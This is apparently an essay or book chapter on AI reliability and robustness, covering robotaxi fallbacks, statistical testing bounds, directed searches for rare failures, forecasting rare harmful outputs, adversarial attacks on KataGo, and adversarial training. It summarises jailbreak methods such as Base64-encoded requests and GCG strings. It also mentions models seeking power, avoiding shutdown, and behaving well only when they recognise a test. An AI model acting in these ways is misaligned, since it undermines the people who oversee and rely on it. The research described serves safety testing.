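Each waiting car was following a reasonable rule. Let $p$ be the probability that carrying on causes an accident, $H$ the harm of that accident, and $S$ the harm from stopping. Stopping is better when

$$pH>S$$

Suppose $p$ is one in 10,000 and $H$ is a million units, so $pH$, the expected harm from going, is 100. If a single stopped car does 1 unit of harm by holding up traffic, it should wait. But once cars have blocked many junctions and an ambulance can't get through, one more stopped car might do 500 units of harm, and then it should go, or at least get out of the way. A car that treats $S$, the harm from stopping, as small and fixed will keep stopping even as that harm grows.

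Moving out of the way can also be the wrong choice. In 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's competitor Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along because it had failed to recognise that she was underneath. Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, and in most collisions it clears the road for others. But this car needed to stay where it was, unlike the cars that stopped in the power cut. Choosing the right fallback required the understanding of the situation that the system had just lost. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and that the company eventually ceased operations.

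Many AI systems have no neutral action. A software agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave them split between the old system and the new, so that doctors can't find them. Its developers could make each change reversible, so that the records stay usable wherever the agent stops. They have to plan for this from the start, because an agent that has already deleted the originals can't fall back to them. Reversibility isn't enough for an agent controlling a patient's breathing, because somebody has to take over within minutes if it stops.

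After making repairs to deal with power cuts, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operators for such emergencies. More operators would shorten the wait for remote help, but only while the cars can reach them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after the power cut, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could block roads, knock out traffic lights and cut the phone network all at once, leaving the cars to rely on whatever fallback their developers had already tested.

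## Finding and preparing for failure regions in advance

Companies can prepare their cars for earthquakes in San Francisco because they know earthquakes happen there. Many other *failure regions*, meaning sets of situations in which a model fails, stay unknown until a search or an accident reveals them. The usual way to search is to test the model on many cases. If it passes them all, a short calculation shows how much that proves.

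If a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is about 5% when $pn=3$. After $n$ trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is at most one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure.

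This bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a model always fails in some region, and one in a million test cases lands there. The chance that any of the 300,000 trials lands there is only 26%, so the model will probably pass. The bound is still correct for the test mix, where this region causes only one failure per million cases. But if users reach the region once per thousand uses after deployment, it will cause 1,000 failures per million uses, a hundred times the bound. Detecting the region with 95% confidence would take about three million trials drawn from the test mix, or about 3,000 drawn from real use.

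### Counting faults and measuring reliability

Software engineers call the frequency of each situation in real use the *operational profile*. A program's failure rate depends on this profile as well as on the program itself, so the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. A program that mishandles dates before 1970 may be fine for an online shop but useless for an archive. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that developers should assess language models in the same way, for specified users and conditions.

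Zhao separates tests meant to find faults from tests meant to measure reliability. Fault-finding tests concentrate on hard and suspicious cases, while reliability tests have to imitate ordinary use and may reveal fewer new faults. The number of faults is a poor measure of reliability because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a study of nine large IBM products, Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

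Whether the 5,000-year faults matter depends on how many copies are running. Across a million machines, each of these faults would cause about 200 failures a year. A popular AI model runs on a similar scale, so even a very rare failure may happen often across all its copies.

Operational profiles are also hard to obtain for language models because tasks differ among users and change over time. Answers within a conversation depend on each other, so 2,000 answers may contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials. An update to the model can make earlier results irrelevant.

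### Searching where failures are likely

Random testing can miss errors that are easy to find by other means. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. One network made no errors on 10 million random points, so its failure rate on such points was probably below one in three million. But its learned boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the axes were too short or too long to separate the two spheres. A random point lies at an angle to all the axes, so the errors along them mostly cancel out. The network misclassifies points along a bad axis, and a search that moves towards higher loss can reach them.

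In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a directed search to find rare failures and estimate how common they are. ("Five nines" means success 99.999% of the time.) They wrote templates for school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, each giving about 100,000 problems. A model answered each problem several times, and it failed a problem if the correct answer wasn't the one it gave most often.

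The failures were concentrated on a few inputs. In a template about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b came from problems in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In a template about coffee, 86% of the failures of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math came from problems in which the water term in the sugar-to-water ratio was 1. The model tended to convert the cup of water into teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for.

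Kim and colleagues exploited this with the *cross-entropy method*, which gradually concentrates the samples on inputs that cause failures:

1. Give every possible value of each blank the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of problems and keep the ones the model gets wrong.
3. For each blank, calculate how often each value occurs among these failures, correcting for any values that the current probabilities favour.
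4. Move the probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix in some of the original uniform distribution, so that every problem stays possible, and draw the final sample.

This sample contains far too many failures to be representative, so each failure gets a smaller weight. If $P(z)$ is the original probability of problem $z$, $Q(z)$ its probability after the search, and $f(z)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure rate from $N$ problems is

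$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(z_i)\,\frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}$$

For example, suppose a blank has 20 possible values, and the model fails 2% of the time on one of them and never on the others. The true failure rate is 0.1%, so 10,000 uniform samples contain about 10 failures. If the search learns to choose the bad value half the time, 10,000 samples contain about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the estimate is still 0.1%, but it is much more precise because it uses ten times as many failures.

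On one template, the method reached the same precision as uniform testing with 156 times fewer samples for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but this was an outlier. The largest reduction for any other pair of model and template was about 17-fold, and for some pairs there was practically none. The estimates did reveal differences that are hard to see in ordinary scores. On one template, three models all had an accuracy above 99.9%, but the least reliable failed 2.4 times as often as the most reliable.

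The search can't close in on a failure region until a sample happens to land in it, because the probabilities don't change after a batch with no failures. Kim and colleagues left out model-template pairs with too few failures to estimate. The method also adjusts each blank separately, which probably makes it weaker when only an unusual combination of values causes failure. Most importantly, somebody has to write the template, and the search can only find failures within it. Varying the numbers in a juggling problem, for example, won't reveal that the model fails when the problem is in verse.

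Other searches look for a variety of failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which collects different settings in which a game-playing agent does badly, without training an opponent against it. Collecting different settings reduces the risk of finding the same weakness repeatedly, but the search can still vary only what its designers allow.

### Forecasting from near misses

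A test can provide evidence of danger even if the model never fails in it. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. They measured it for a modest number of requests and used the highest values to predict the highest value among many more requests.

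Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it approximately follows

$$-\ln p_n=C\,n^{-k}$$

They fitted the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten requests with the highest probabilities. Suppose one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Then $-\ln p_n$ falls from 13.8 at 100 requests to 9.2 at 1,000, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 and 4.1 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests should therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

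To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their misuse experiments, the method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make an unsafe model look safe.

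The total risk can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-20,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%.

The method also forecast fairly accurately how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, across many different instructions about its role. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

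Jones and colleagues forecast what happens with more requests of the same kind. They didn't test what happens when the kind of request changes, and they point out that real attackers adapt to the model. They also had to know which behaviour to look for. They describe different weaknesses in a directed search, which can find failures so rare that no user would meet them and can miss common ones by searching the wrong sort of input.

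### Superhuman Go programs and their weaknesses

Once developers have found a failure region, they can train the model on examples from it. This is called *adversarial training* when the examples come from a search for inputs that make the model fail. The board game Go is a good test of it because there are few legal moves, the rules always settle who won, and the best programs are far stronger than any person.

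KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

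The first adversary led a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary against the patched program. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, apparently before KataGo detected the danger. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

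The adversary is a weak Go player that amateurs can beat. Human experts can learn the ring attack and use it without a computer. KataGo had played an enormous number of games, but always against an opponent that played the same way it did, so its training gave it little practice against this attack.

KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. This worked well against the original attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network released in May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, even without searching ahead. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether this and two other defences could withstand *new* adversaries. The table gives their results, plus one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much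 of this work. The third column shows how much KataGo, or the program that replaced it, searched before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at the lowest setting, 512.

| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Same new ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
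| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

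In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. All the other attacks in the table use rings. People see only slight differences between these rings and can defend against all of them in much the same way. The trained networks learned to handle the rings they were trained against, but couldn't reliably handle slightly different ones.

In each of the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved program. Each version of the program usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it could search ahead a little. But the final adversary could still beat the final program, and it took only about a quarter as much computing to train.

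The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the older design caused the weakness. The new program also lost to ring attacks. Combining the two designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that one such network greatly reduced the success rate of a ring attack that had worked about 70% of the time.

These results are discouraging, because few tasks offer better conditions for training a robust program. But defending against any *fixed* attack took little computing, and new attacks usually became harder to find or worked less well against deeper search. One adversary won only 4% of games at the higher search setting. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle was the computing needed to produce them, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

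The test was also harsh, because each adversary could train without limit against an unchanging copy of its opponent. People who attack a publicly available model have the same advantage, but a hospital's patients don't adapt to the weaknesses of its software.

Results for language models are similar. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together. After this training, the success rates of four kinds of adaptive attack against one model fell from 45–62% to 7–25%. The most successful attack afterwards was GCG, which adds strings of characters that usually look like nonsense, whereas the defence had focused on human-readable prompts.

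### Whether enough training removes the weaknesses

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether this process would eventually work. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. These are inputs that look typical but make the network behave in a way nobody intended. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them, and he didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that getting every slightly altered image right takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

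The standard form of adversarial training for images, due to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, makes clear what has to go right. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, it aims for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, a search finds the alteration $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the loss highest. Training then changes the parameters to reduce that loss. Madry and colleagues trained a network this way on handwritten digits. A person would often understand the alterations that could still fool the network, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 4.

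Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that altered photographs changed people's judgements as well as those of specially trained classifiers, which is further evidence for Christiano's view. People shared some of the classifiers' remaining weaknesses, so the training seems to have removed many of the errors that only machines make.

The Go results support Yudkowsky more than Christiano, because the weaknesses that survived training were ones that people don't share. They don't refute Christiano, because his prediction assumed enough capacity and data, and only a small fraction of KataGo's games started from positions with rings. Their views are hard to test against each other because neither specifies an amount of computing. The practical question is how quickly the effort needed to find the next weakness rises compared with the effort needed to fix it, and nobody has measured this for general-purpose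 models.

Wei Dai objects that adversarial training needs a model of the attack, which the limit $\epsilon$ provides in the formula. Such a limit is reasonable for small changes to a photograph of a cat. But if a very capable AI system searches for plans that a network will score highly, it could propose anything, so there is no natural limit on $\delta$. The difficulty he raised about finding the right answers also applies, because the label $y$ of a familiar plan can't be reused for a plan that differs greatly from every familiar one. Dai suspects that adversarial training makes a network rely less on particular features without fixing the underlying problem.

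*Latent adversarial training* partly removes the need for a model of the attack. It searches for changes to the network's internal activity, rather than its input, that make the network misbehave. Developers then train the network to behave well despite those changes. One internal change might correspond to many inputs that nobody has found, and Tseng and colleagues suggest the method as a faster way to train against more attacks. But developers still have to choose how large the changes can be, and some changes might produce internal states that no input could. Developers also need to recognise misbehaviour, so the problem of labels remains.

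### Broader examples of good conduct

Some failures occur because safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining. In a 2024 talk, *Paradigms and Robustness*, Alex Wei of OpenAI gave the example of a harmful request written in Base64, a code that represents text as a string of letters and digits. An early version of Anthropic's Claude understood such requests from its pretraining but had apparently not learned to refuse them. Wei favored letting models reason before answering, so they could decode a request and then consider whether to help. OpenAI's first reasoning models resisted such attacks better. Wei accepted that reasoning can't settle cases where the safety policy itself is ambiguous.

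Developers could also widen the safety training. A 2026 proposal uses the example of a network that learns to recognise forks with three and five prongs. A four-pronged fork lies in a gap between these familiar cases, and a two-pronged one lies outside their range. The developers can fill the gap and decide in advance whether a two-pronged object should count as a fork.

For AI systems, the proposal would widen the training examples to cover more types of decision, including whether to evade human control, what to do with a chance to take power, and how to think about one's own goals. It would also vary everything that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting, the length of the task and how much the system reasons first. The extra examples might be only a small part of all training, but that could be enough to matter, since placing coins randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training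 levels made the agent's failure much rarer.

The researchers who added those coins already knew what to vary. Nobody has a list of the features that matter for an AI system's conduct, and there may be many. If a training set covers a range of values in each of 100 independent dimensions, widening every range by 10% multiplies the volume to cover by about 14,000. A few thousand new examples would be spread thinly over that volume. They could still help if the model learned a general rule from them, but the developers would then be relying on generalisation again.

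Staged examples of dramatic choices may also look artificial. One reader of the proposal believed that Anthropic had tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it had made the model more likely to recognise tests. If a model learns "behave well when this looks like a test", more examples of the same kind will strengthen the wrong rule. The examples may also conflict with the rest of the training. A model that has learned to pursue power in thousands of tasks, and then learns to say that it would never seek power, may later conclude from its own behaviour that this statement is false.

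### Preparation as the goal

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design is inadequate for the situation. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Developers try to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Directed search turns unknown unsafe scenarios into known ones, which training, a tested fallback or a restriction on use can then make safe.

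The unknown unsafe group will never be empty, but testers can sometimes estimate how much is left in it. Suppose they run 100,000 trials that match real use, sort the failures into kinds, and find 20 kinds that occurred exactly once. They can then use a formula developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate that the next trial has about a 20 in 100,000 chance, or 0.02%, of revealing a new kind of failure. If most kinds have occurred many times, few common ones are likely to be missing. This estimate depends on the operational profile as much as the $3/n$ bound does.

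This goal is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a guarantee for every possible input. A robotaxi doesn't need to handle every arrangement of objects that physics allows, as long as it handles the ones it meets and stops safely in most of the others. Carlsmith's standard for AI systems is similar, requiring safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs they actually encounter. If failures are as concentrated as they were in the mathematics problems, developers can remove most of them by fixing a few regions. Preparation also improves with experience, whereas the impossibility theorems for learning from examples apply however long developers work.

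The case against this approach is that people want general agents for situations that nobody has listed. A carmaker can describe a city's roads in advance because they change slowly, but a company that wants an agent to respond to new kinds of fraud can't supply examples of them beforehand. The agent's own actions also help determine which situations it meets next, so its operational profile isn't fixed before it starts work. Restricting the agent to prepared situations would make it safer but remove much of the reason for using it.

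Learning from experience also works poorly if, as Karnofsky warns, a single failure could be irreversible. Developers would have to find such a failure region beforehand. The Go results are worrying because an opponent that searches for weaknesses can make a very rare situation common. There was almost no sign of the rings in KataGo's ordinary games, but the adversary produced them in nearly every game.

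A possible compromise is to list harms instead of situations. Nobody can list every request that a hospital's AI assistant will receive, but there may be only a few dozen ways for it to change a dose, delete a record or send data outside the hospital. Developers can search for failures that end in each of these actions, and require a person to approve the most harmful ones, whatever led to them. This works best for agents with narrow powers. An agent that can write and run any program, or persuade people to act for it, can cause the same harms through a series of steps that each look ordinary, and listing every such series would be as hard as listing every situation.
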